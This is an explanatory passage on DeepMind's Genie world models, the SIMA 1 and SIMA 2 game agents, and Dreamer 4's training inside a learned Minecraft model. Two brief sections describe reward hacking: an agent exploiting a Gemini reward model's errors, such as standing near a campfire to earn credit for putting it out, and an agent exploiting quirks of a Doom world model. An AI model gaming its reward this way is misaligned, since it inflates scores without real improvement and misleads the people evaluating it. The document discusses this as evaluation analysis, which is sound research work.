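News reports give different figures for how long a Genie world lasts, partly because they mix up three quantities. A model's memory is how much of the preceding video it can use to generate the next frame. Coherence is how long a world lasts before it visibly degrades. A product's time limit is the longest session the company allows, which it can set for reasons of cost.

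A generated world can stay coherent for longer than the model's memory lasts. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* reports that Genie 3 stays consistent for "multiple minutes" but takes into account only up to a minute of earlier detail. If a player keeps walking down a street, the model needs only the recent frames to continue the street convincingly. But if the player turns round after three minutes and the model's memory covers only one, it may have to invent the buildings again.

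| | Memory | Coherence | Product's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video | No figure published | Never a product |
| Genie 2 | First signs, no exact figure | About 20 seconds | Never a product |
| Genie 3 | Up to a minute | A few minutes | 60 seconds from January 2026, 3 minutes from November |
| Genie 4 | Not published | Between one minute and "a few minutes", depending on the source | About one minute |

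Sources disagree about what Genie 4's two-minute figure measures. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reported that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. But DeepMind had already said that Genie 3 stayed coherent for a few minutes, so that can't be the comparison. gen-ai.news gives two minutes as the maximum length of an experience, up from one minute, which fits Project Genie's old 60-second cap much better.

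Google DeepMind advertised "a few minutes" of continuous interaction on its Genie 4 page while only testers had access. Google opened the model to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, and Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported the next day that the official page now listed about one minute. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older Genie 3 for longer sessions. Genie 3 sessions in the app can now last three minutes, and users can link several worlds for a longer journey.

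It is therefore hard to say whether Genie 4 stays coherent for longer than Genie 3. Its better visuals and added sound probably make each second more expensive to generate, so the shorter limit may reflect cost more than ability. Three minutes is enough for short tasks like those in XLand, but far too short for a match of Dota 2.

### Realistic pictures and correct physics

Google DeepMind presents Genie 4 as a world simulator in which objects collide, water flows and trees sway in the wind. Critics of such claims reply that a convincing picture is weak evidence of correct physics. Most viewers won't notice if a ball rolls off a table and lands 20 centimetres from where it should, but a robot that learned to catch balls in that world would miss real ones.

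The way these models learn gives some support to the objection. Genie 1 was trained to predict the tokens of recorded videos, and its loss has no term for mass or force. The videos came from platform games, where characters often change direction in mid-air, so accurate predictions would sometimes have to break the laws of physics. Genie 1's measures of video quality and control don't test whether an object lands in the right place.

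Typed instructions create another problem, because following the user and following physics are different goals. One of DeepMind's demonstrations of Genie 4 shows a robot arm dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". The sparks appear because the prompt asks for them, and a real pipette would not normally produce any. A clip that shows an event described in its prompt is evidence only that the model follows the prompt. Another prompt, for an underwater scene with two axolotls, ends with an instruction not to mix species or add legs, which suggests that its writer had seen the model do so, or at least expected it to.

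DeepMind is fairly frank about the faults. Its list of limitations for Genie 4 covers six areas:

- Details and objects can change or drift, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around.
- Interactions between users, several independent agents and their shared surroundings are hard to model accurately.
- The model can't reproduce real places perfectly.
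- Writing is often legible only if the words are in the prompt.
- Sessions are limited to a few minutes.
- The sound is not always accurate.

Genie 3's stated faults in 2025 already included four of these: the limits on session length, multiple agents, real places and writing. The list has no separate entry for physics, but Google's November announcement names "intricate physical interactions" and delays in the camera's response among the problems the company is still working on. Project Genie had come with a plainer warning, quoted in PetaPixel's *Google Unleashes Project Genie, Letting Users Create Virtual Worlds From Still Photos* (2026), that its worlds might not always follow "real-world physics".

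The best way to test the objection is to film a real event, show a model the beginning, and compare its continuation with what happened. Motamed and colleagues did this in 2025 with a benchmark called Physics-IQ, which includes collisions and moving liquids. They tested several video generators, including OpenAI's Sora, and found that the models' understanding of physics was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked, so visual quality is a poor substitute for measuring the physics. They did not test Genie, and video generators have improved since then, so the result doesn't show how accurate Genie 4 is.

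How accurate the simulated physics must be depends on what an agent is supposed to learn. An agent learning to find a red door needs the door to stay where it was, so memory and coherence matter more than exact forces. Small errors in friction or weight, however, could teach a robot the wrong way to pour or grasp. DeepMind has begun to experiment with Genie 4 for robotics but has not published a comparison of the model's predictions with recordings of real robots.

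Genie also lacks the built-in reward that DeepMind's older simulators had. XLand's program stored the position of every object, so it could calculate the reward. Genie produces only images and, since Genie 4, sound. Training an agent by RL in one of its worlds therefore requires another way to judge success, such as a second model that evaluates the video, and that model can make mistakes too.

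## SIMA and SIMA 2, 2024 to 2025: following instructions in 3D games

Commercial video games, like Genie's generated worlds, offer no reward for following an instruction. A space game may track a player's money and health, but it has no score for piling up rocks to mark a spot. DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) project did not use rewards at first. Its first agent learned by copying people as they followed instructions in 3D games.

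Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA, now known as SIMA 1, in March 2024. The company described it as a shift from mastering individual games towards a "general, instructable game-playing AI agent", and said that high scores were not the aim. SIMA 1 does small tasks, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, in many different games.

### Screen in, keys out

SIMA 1 receives the on-screen image and a written instruction, and outputs key presses and mouse movements. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues chose this interface because it works in almost any game (*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, 2024). Their long-term goal was an agent that could do anything a person can do in any simulated 3D environment.

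OpenAI had made much the same choice for Universe in 2016, but it expected agents to learn through trial and error. The SIMA team said this was impractical for commercial games because each copy needs its own graphics processor, so they could not run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as RL projects often do. The games also keep running while the agent works out its next action.

The team used seven commercial games and four research simulators. The games included Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that causes havoc; Satisfactory, in which the player builds factories on an alien planet; and Valheim, a survival game based on Norse myth. The eleven environments had much more in common than Gato's tasks did. They all show a 3D world through the character's eyes or from just behind its shoulder, so walking, looking around and picking things up work in similar ways.

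Paid participants supplied the recordings. In some sessions one person played freely, and the team added instructions to the recording afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions and a second person carried them out. The second method guarantees that the instruction came before the action, whereas an instruction written afterwards might describe something the player did by accident.

SIMA 1 processed the screen with two pretrained networks, one trained to match the details of images with words and the other to predict video. Abi Raad and colleagues trained both a little further on game recordings, then trained the rest of the agent from random weights by behaviour cloning. Because the part that processes instructions also started from random weights, SIMA 1 could understand only the vocabulary of its gameplay labels, according to *SIMA 2*. The team focused on instructions that take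 less than about ten seconds to carry out.

An agent trained this way may ignore the instruction and do whatever players usually do in a similar scene. If there is a carrot beside a knife and a cutting board, it can guess the task without reading anything. During play, SIMA 1 therefore computes its policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\pi_{CFG} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\left(\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\right)$$

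$\pi$ stands for the scores the policy gives to possible actions, the dot marks the missing instruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the agent is walking along a path and the user types "jump". The instruction raises the score for jumping from 1.0 to 1.5, but continuing to walk scores 2.0 with or without it, so the agent would most likely keep walking. With $\lambda$ at 2, the score for jumping rises to $1.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, which makes jumping more likely than walking. When the team switched this correction off in three research simulators, SIMA 1 did noticeably worse.

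### One agent against seven specialists

Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA 1 on 1,485 tasks in seven of the environments. The research simulators could check success directly. In two of the commercial games, a program looked for messages on the screen, such as one reporting that the player had collected wood. For most other tasks, people with at least 16 hours' experience of the game watched recordings of the agent, usually five per recording. They marked an attempt as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

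Beyond the most basic skills, how well the agent predicted human actions in recordings it had not seen was at best weakly related to its success in the games, though it is much easier to measure. Behaviour cloning trains the agent to make these predictions, so an agent can get better at its training objective without becoming a much better player.

To test whether training on many games helped, the team also trained a specialist for each of the seven environments. The specialists had the same pretrained vision networks but learned to act only from recordings of their own environment. SIMA 1 did better than the specialists in all seven, by 67% on average. A 67% improvement would raise a 30% success rate to about 50%.

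Gato mostly performed worse than its specialist teachers, and its developers found little transfer between distant domains. SIMA 1 is better evidence that breadth helps, because it outperformed specialists that had the same pretraining. This supports the forecast's claim that general ability comes from varied environments, at least when the environments resemble one another. But SIMA 1 also learned from far more human play than any specialist did. The team did not train a specialist on an equal amount of play from one game, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and more data.

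Pretraining helped too, though less consistently. Average performance fell when the team replaced the pretrained vision networks with one trained from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant in three of the seven environments. An agent that never received instructions did very poorly in every environment, which suggests that the tests measured whether an agent followed instructions.

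SIMA 1 was still well below human level. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a game about exploring planets, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for the agent without instructions. The players' score looks low partly because the judges were strict. For example, some players failed a task to recharge a mining beam because they opened their starship's menu first.

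### Games left out of training

In a harder test, the team trained new agents on all but one of the environments and tested each on the one left out. These agents could follow general instructions like "go down the hill". They could also grab an object of a given colour, since most games use the left mouse button for this. They nearly always beat the agent without instructions, and in a few environments they matched or beat the specialist.

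This test was flawed because the vision networks had already trained on images from some of the held-out games. They had not trained on images from Goat Simulator 3, and there the agent that had never played the game did about as well as the specialist. The specialist was probably weak, though, because the team had relatively few recordings of the game. It was still better at actions peculiar to Goat Simulator 3, while the other agent was better at skills that many games share.

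Linxi "Jim" Fan, an Nvidia researcher who had worked on an early OpenAI project to control a computer by keyboard and mouse, called the work "an interesting advance for embodied agents across multiple simulations", according to Slashdot's *Google DeepMind's Latest AI Agent Learned To Play Goat Simulator 3*. That seems about right, because the agent had learned something that carried over to other games but succeeded a third of the time in No Man's Sky.

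### SIMA 2 starts from Gemini

In November 2025 DeepMind announced SIMA 2, which still plays games using the screen, keyboard and mouse but replaces the original agent with a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller large language models. It uses a small model because larger ones respond too slowly.

| | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained vision networks, the rest from random weights | Gemini Flash-Lite |
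| Input | Screen and written instruction | Screen, text and pictures |
| Output | Keys and mouse | Keys and mouse, replies to the user, reasoning |
| Training | Behaviour cloning on human play | Behaviour cloning on a mixture of data, then RL |

Recorded human play still makes up most of the game data. DeepMind splits the recordings into short clips, each pairing one instruction with the matching frames and actions. The agent learns to control a character from these clips, but they don't show what the player was thinking.

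DeepMind therefore made what it calls bridge data. It chose a relatively small number of good recordings and used the larger Gemini Pro model to write reasoning and dialogue to fit them. The reasoning had to be consistent with what the player could see at that moment. Some examples also include steps where the player does nothing, so that the agent learns to stand still once it has finished. Because Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning afterward, the reasoning is a plausible explanation of the player's actions and may differ from the player's real reasons.

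The last part of the training data comes from Gemini's original pretraining and is unrelated to games. *SIMA 2* describes mixing in this data as crucial for keeping the model's existing abilities. Google had kept older data in RT-2's training for the same reason.

After this stage, SIMA 2 practised in the games and learned from verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks. Each task had a saved game to start from, an instruction and a program that checked the result. For instance, the agent might start near some trees and be told to gather wood, and the program would look for a message that the player had collected some. SIMA 2 could also earn rewards by correctly answering questions about what was on the screen. People suggested most of the tasks, and DeepMind removed those that a person could not finish in time.

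The forecast was that agents would learn mainly from reward, whereas SIMA 2 could already read, see and play before reward was used to refine it. It's unclear how much this training contributed, because DeepMind reports how it changed SIMA 2's results in maths and coding but not how much it raised success in the games.

### From a frame to a key press

In one example from *SIMA 2*, the user types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato". The agent receives the latest frame of the game at 720p, along with recent frames, earlier instructions, and its own previous reasoning and replies.

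In its private reasoning, SIMA 2 writes that a ripe tomato is red, so the red house down the street on the right must be the target. It then tells the user where it is going.

The next part of its output describes a short series of actions in a fixed text format. A program with no AI in it converts this text into commands for the game. For example, the program might hold down the W key, which makes the character walk forward in most games, and move the mouse to the right by the amount given in the text. The agent can use 96 keys, the mouse buttons and a fixed set of mouse movements.

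As the character walks and turns, the game draws new frames, and SIMA 2 soon receives one of them. If the house is now straight ahead, SIMA 2 can keep walking without turning. It doesn't need to write new reasoning or speak to the user at every step. When it reaches the house, it should stop and tell the user it has arrived.

SIMA 1 would probably have failed at this task unless a player had mentioned ripe tomatoes in its training data. SIMA 2 gets the connection between tomatoes and red from Gemini. It can also follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, though all its game training was in English, and it can chop down a tree when the user sends only pictures of an axe and a tree. DeepMind gives examples of these abilities but no success rates, so it's unclear how reliable they are.

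### Near human level, on short tasks

In the ten environments it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players. DeepMind's chart shows the average success rates without exact numbers, but Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent* puts them at about 65% for SIMA 2 and 31% for SIMA 1.

The comparison with people depends partly on the time limits. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and players sometimes failed because they weren't paying attention at the start, had a slow connection, or couldn't use the menus quickly enough. They did better when DeepMind tested them without time limits. An agent that never gets distracted has an advantage in a three-second task that it might not have in longer play.

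SIMA 2 nearly matched people at handling objects and interacting with machines and characters. It was weaker at gathering resources, and especially at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the deer if it runs.

The comparison with SIMA 1 also needs care, because DeepMind made the tests harder in ways that suit the newer agent. The agent now passes some tasks only if it stops once it has finished, which SIMA 2's bridge data taught it to do. Other tasks give several instructions in a row. Both changes are reasonable, since an agent that keeps moving after it reaches its goal is not very useful. SIMA 2 also had different training data and a stage of RL, so Gemini alone may not account for all of the improvement.

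### Minecraft and ASKA

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games that were not part of its game training. One was Minecraft, where the tests used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. The other was ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village.

In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed 26 types of task, while SIMA 1 completed only two, gathering dirt and fighting a spider. Each type had 15 starting worlds, and the agent did not have to succeed in all of them, so the count measures range more than reliability. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. SIMA 2 could search for a campfire, recognise it from a distance and walk to it. SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

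DeepMind also recruited video game players who had never played these two games and gave them written instructions on the controls and main rules. On their first attempts, the players succeeded at roughly 19% of a set of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of a set of 25 ASKA tasks.

These scores show how hard the tasks are, but they are weaker evidence of whether SIMA 2 plays like a person. People learned so fast that after two or three tasks DeepMind no longer considered them beginners. They also tended to run out of time, whereas SIMA 2 more often failed because it explored badly. *SIMA 2* advises against reading too much into the comparison with people.

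SIMA 2 also had some prior knowledge of Minecraft, because Gemini's pretraining data contain a great deal about the game. DeepMind chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is a fairer test of how the agent handles unfamiliar games because it went on sale only in June 2024. Gemini's training data may still have included some descriptions or pictures of ASKA, since DeepMind announced SIMA 2 seventeen months later.

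A third game, The Gunk, is an adventure about cleaning up a polluted planet with a suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions. It read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. None of its training games had this tool, so it seems to have relied on the on-screen text instead of practice.

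DeepMind contrasts these results with the brittleness of early agents trained from scratch, citing the Breakout experiments in which A3C struggled after the paddle was shifted by a few pixels. A3C is a rather old baseline, and DeepMind's AdA, from 2023, would be a stronger one. Nobody has trained an agent like AdA on SIMA's games, so there is no direct comparison, and the cost of running thousands of copies of each game would make one very difficult.

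### Gemini without the game training

DeepMind also tested whether ordinary Gemini models could play the games, as they might if Gemini's knowledge explains so much of SIMA 2's success. It gave two models, with no training on game recordings, the same kind of tasks in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and Pro at 7.0%, even though the team put considerable effort into writing prompts that would elicit valid actions.

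This is probably the most informative result in the project. SIMA 2 began as the same kind of Flash-Lite model that scored 3.2%, so it gained nearly all of its skill at these tasks only after training on actions. DeepMind concludes that the ability to act in such worlds does not emerge from pretraining on language and images at its current scale. In 2022, Nando de Freitas argued that the remaining progress to general AI was a matter of scale. Pro is a much stronger model than Flash-Lite and scored twice as high, but 7% is still very low.

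The result doesn't show what the models lacked. They may have understood the scene but not known how far to move the mouse to turn the character by 30 degrees, which people learn by feel and seldom write down. Pro may also have responded too slowly for games that run in real time. More practice with the output format might also have helped, regardless of how well the models understood the games.

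In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new Minecraft world with the single goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents played by writing programs with Mineflayer, the same set of ready-made commands that Voyager used in 2023, so they didn't have to deal with the screen and the controls. They won on the Easy setting after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Faldor and colleagues believe this is the first time AI agents have completed the game on their own.

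The agents read their position, health and error messages as text and never saw the screen or used a keyboard, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026). Their programs were running only 40% of the time. The agents spent the rest reading results and deciding what to do next. The fight with the dragon took almost 14 hours because ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it. About 21 hours into the run, one agent discovered that it could pile up dirt, climb to the crystals and break them by hand. The team then needed just over five more hours to destroy all ten and kill the dragon.

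SIMA 2 can't stop to think for that long during a three-second task. The contrast suggests that Gemini's planning and knowledge are far ahead of its ability to see and move. But Argon came out nearly a year after SIMA 2, and some of the difference must come from the better model. An untrained Argon might also do better than 7% with a keyboard and mouse.

### What fine-tuning cost

Training a language model on key presses can make it worse at other tasks. DeepMind compared SIMA 2 with its original Gemini model on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science. The table gives the change as a share of the original model's score, after supervised fine-tuning alone and after supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

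| Test | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (maths) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls the reductions in maths and science "modest". That's fair for coding, but a loss of almost a fifth in science is considerable. If the original model answered 60% of the science questions correctly, SIMA 2 would answer about 48% correctly. DeepMind's conclusion that SIMA 2 acts fluently "without sacrificing the reasoning capabilities of its foundation" is too strong.

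DeepMind's claim that RL caused no significant further loss is better supported. The average loss across the three tests was about 15% before RL and 14% after it, though coding and science got worse while maths recovered. Each AIME paper has only 15 questions, so part of the swing in maths may be due to chance.

Calling the loss "modest" makes more sense in comparison with models trained on robot actions alone, which other researchers have reported can no longer hold a conversation. The loss may also matter little in practice, because a stronger model can do the difficult thinking. In one setup, Gemini Pro periodically watches the recent video, sends SIMA 2 instructions and writes itself a summary to use as memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram and played a guessing game in which the agent explored the world and asked the user questions.

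### Practice without people

SIMA 2 was still far from perfect in ASKA, and collecting human recordings for every new game would be slow and expensive. DeepMind instead tried having the agent learn ASKA from its own practice, with two other Gemini models in place of people.

The first, called the task setter, uses the current state of the game to generate a task the agent can probably do, such as picking up some nearby sticks. SIMA 2 then attempts it. The second, the reward model, gives a video of the attempt a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. DeepMind trains the agent on these scored attempts, then runs the improved version in the game to produce more.

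In the first experiment, DeepMind fixed the list of tasks to measure progress. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, concentrating on skills needed to advance in the game. It also had information on which skills were weak. ASKA's crafting menu, for example, looked quite different from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it until the task setter gave it more practice. DeepMind then tested the agent by having a person guide it through the game's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings a player has to make. Within an hour of play,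 the agent got as far as building a shelter, much further than the original SIMA 2. DeepMind also ran the practice loop in worlds generated by Genie 3.

*SIMA 2* describes this as learning new skills "from scratch", but the agent already had Gemini's pretraining and its training on other games. An agent that started from random weights would have done almost nothing worth rewarding. The new result is that SIMA 2 improved at ASKA without human demonstrations of the game or access to the game's internal state. This comes closer to the old forecast than anything else in the project, though the reward now comes from a model trained largely on human data.

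### Gemini as coach and examiner

In the first experiment, the same reward model both trained and graded the agent. If the model makes errors, the agent can learn to exploit them, and its score will rise without any real improvement. For example, if the reward model often wrongly gives credit for putting out a campfire when the character is only standing near it, an agent could score highly by learning to stand near campfires.

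DeepMind adjusted the reward model's scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of recordings. That should remove obvious errors, but the set of recordings was small, and an agent that trains against the reward model for many rounds may find behaviour that does not appear in them.

The technology tree is a better check because a player can't build a shelter without the right materials, however convincing the video looks. The agent must have learned to gather and craft. But a person chose each instruction, so this test doesn't show that SIMA 2 could plan the steps itself. It also covers only some of the skills in the first experiment.

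DeepMind could have checked this more directly with its automatic tests for ASKA, which look for text on the screen and don't use Gemini. It had used these tests to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2, but did not report the self-improved agent's results on them. The claim that the agent learned to get further in the game has independent support, but the claim that it overtook experienced players rests on Gemini's judgement.

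### Outside reactions and the search for a longer game

When DeepMind announced *SIMA 2*, it called the agent a significant step towards artificial general intelligence and a strong path towards robotics. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, was more cautious. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded, and he described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode". He was open-minded about robotics but said that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". It is easier, for example, because physics is the same in every building, and harder because a robot can't undo a mistake by reloading a saved game.

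The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* compares SIMA 2 to Voyager because both use a large language model to play games. The similarity is limited, since SIMA 2's model is trained further to operate the controls, while Voyager used its model without further training.

DeepMind lists several weaknesses that its short tests don't fully capture. SIMA 2 has trouble with long tasks with many steps and with checking whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because a longer history would slow its responses. It still makes mistakes in precise control and in understanding complicated scenes. At launch, DeepMind gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

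SIMA 2 was still the current version in August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described DeepMind's next steps in games. Reports on Genie 4 that October, such as The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, said SIMA could train in Genie 4's worlds but didn't mention a new version of SIMA.

DeepMind has instead chosen EVE Online, a space simulation in which thousands of players have traded, fought and formed alliances in the same universe since 2003. The game should expose SIMA 2's main weaknesses. Moufarek and Bolton want agents that can remember events from long before the start of a model's context, keep learning without losing old skills, and plan over weeks, months or years. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game, away from human players.

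## Training agents inside learned worlds, 2018 to 2026

SIMA 2 needed a running copy of ASKA to practise in. A robot needs a real arm and table, and it may break something early in training. A world model could reduce both the amount of practice in the real environment and the risk of damage, because an agent can practise on the model's predictions and use the real environment only to collect data and check the result.

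### Learning from imagined experience

The world model first learns from recordings to predict what follows an action:

$$(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_t) \sim p_\theta(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $r_t$ is the reward, and the hats mark predictions. Practice starts from a recorded situation. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next situation and the reward, and the policy chooses again. After $H$ steps, this imagined sequence, called a rollout, has a predicted return:

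$$\hat{R} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k} + \gamma^H V(\hat{s}_{t+H})$$

$V$ is a separate estimate of the reward still to come after the rollout ends, so a short rollout can help with a long task. Suppose three imagined steps bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and $V$ is 5 for the final situation. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the predicted return is $0.98 + 4.85 = 5.83$. If $V$ was only 5 for the starting situation, the actions turned out better than expected, and training makes them more likely. The improved policy then produces new rollouts, and the process repeats.

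MuZero, DeepMind's agent for board games and Atari, also learned a model, but it used the model to plan, searching through possible futures before each move. An agent trained in imagination uses its model during training and can then act without it.

In 1991 Richard Sutton described a way to combine real and imagined practice. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar idea with images. Their agent learned to dodge fireballs inside a model of the shooting game Doom and could then do it in the real game. It also found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, but these were useless in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random so that these tricks no longer worked reliably.

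Danijar Hafner and his colleagues developed imagined practice further in a series of agents called Dreamer. The first, from 2019, controlled simulated bodies, and Dreamer 2 played Atari games. Dreamer 3 started from random weights and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 1,400 hours of its own play, with no human data. This was notable because OpenAI's VPT project had found that an agent with random weights couldn't reliably collect logs. But Dreamer 3 had easier controls, with ready-made crafting commands, and it received its inventory contents directly.

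### How Dreamer 4 works

Dreamer 4 is a Minecraft agent that uses only the screen, keyboard and mouse, and it never plays the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play that OpenAI had paid people to produce for its VPT project. The recordings include the players' actions and a log of events, such as mining a piece of iron ore.

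Like the first Genie, the agent has a tokenizer (about 400 million parameters) and a dynamics model (1.6 billion). The tokenizer compresses each frame into 256 short lists of numbers.

To generate a frame, the dynamics model starts with random noise and gradually removes it. During training, it sees mixtures of noise and real frames:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1$$

Here $z_0$ is noise, $z_1$ is the compressed real frame, and $\tau$ sets the mixture, from pure noise at 0 to a clean frame at 1. The model learns to recover $z_1$. Models of this type usually need 64 or more passes to produce a good picture, but Dreamer 4 needs only four because it also learns to replace two small steps with one large one. It generates 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, slightly more than Minecraft's 20.

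After training the world model, Hafner and colleagues add small networks that predict actions and rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining logs or crafting a furnace. The action network learns by behaviour cloning, and the reward network learns from the event log.

The policy then trains in imagination, on rollouts that each start from a recorded piece of play. The dynamics model generates the frames that follow, and the reward network scores success. This training changes only the policy and the value estimate, $V$. It makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse ones less likely, and penalises the policy for moving too far from its cloned version.

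A world model could learn to make tasks look too easy. If it were given the agent's goal as input, such as finding a diamond, it could learn that diamonds tend to appear for agents that want them. Hafner and colleagues therefore let the task influence the policy but not the predicted frames. They also train the dynamics model on ordinary play instead of data selected for successes, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". According to Jackson (2025), in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 likewise responds to an agent's actions but receives no information about the agent's goal.

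### The path to a diamond

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real Minecraft. Each agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes, starting each one in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Cloning from the world model | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from random weights | VPT, cloned from web video |
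|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two columns of results isolate the effect of imagined practice, since both agents use the same world model and recordings. Practice made no real difference for items up to the stone pickaxe, which the cloned agent already made in almost 90% of episodes. For the iron pickaxe, practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0%, and Dreamer 4 also made it sooner, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0.

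The diamond result is based on seven successful episodes, so the 0.7% success rate is a rough estimate. The difference between the two agents is probably real, because if they were equally good, all seven successes would come from Dreamer 4 only about once in 128 times.

World-model pretraining also raised the cloned agent's success rate at obtaining an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, a larger gain than imagined practice added afterwards. It worked better than starting from Gemma 3, a Google model with far more general pretraining on images and text. This suggests that learning to predict a game's frames can be better preparation for playing it than general knowledge. But the world model had trained on all the Minecraft recordings, while Gemma 3 had seen only the parts relevant to the tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

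After 194,000 hours of play in the real game, VPT's later agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes, far more often than Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's result matters mainly for settings where that much real practice would be impossible or unsafe. Hafner and colleagues claim that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than the cloned VPT, but they count the video that OpenAI filtered out before training. Without that video, the ratio is about 28.

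Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed list of 25 steps during the test, starting with ten logs and twenty planks and ending with diamonds. It had to learn how to carry out each step, but Hafner and colleagues had worked out the order.

### Building a wall inside the model

A world model that produces convincing video can still be a poor place for an agent to practise. Hafner and colleagues therefore asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside several models of Minecraft, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. The player could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's world model, but only five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model made by Decart and Etched. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated large structures that nobody had built, so an agent practising there might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall.

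Genie 3 could not be included because it offered only camera movement and one general "interact" button. Its worlds are far more varied than Dreamer 4's, but a player can do much less in them.

Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, and inventory items can become unclear or change. It also needs recorded actions, though surprisingly few. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions achieved 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions brought on one measure of picture accuracy, and all of it on another. In another test, Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary world. The model still learned to respond to actions in the Nether and the End, two very different regions it had seen only in video without actions, and achieved 76% and 80% of the possible improvement on the same two measures.

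This is some evidence that simulators can be learned from web video. But all the footage came from one game with the same controls, and web video is much more varied.

### SIMA 2 practises in Genie 3

SIMA 2 had learned to act in video games and research simulators, but it could already navigate photorealistic worlds that Genie 3 generated. DeepMind then tried to improve it in those worlds, using the same practice loop as in ASKA, with Gemini scoring the attempts.

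DeepMind used urban scenes for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop (training) or reaching a red mushroom (testing). After practice, SIMA 2 scored higher on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks.

*SIMA 2* presents this as the "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model. The idea comes from Jeff Clune, a co-author of the report, who suggested in 2019 that a neural network could generate any kind of environment for an agent to learn in. "Universal" is still too strong a word for Genie 3, which can create a whole street but allows few kinds of interaction and runs for only a few minutes.

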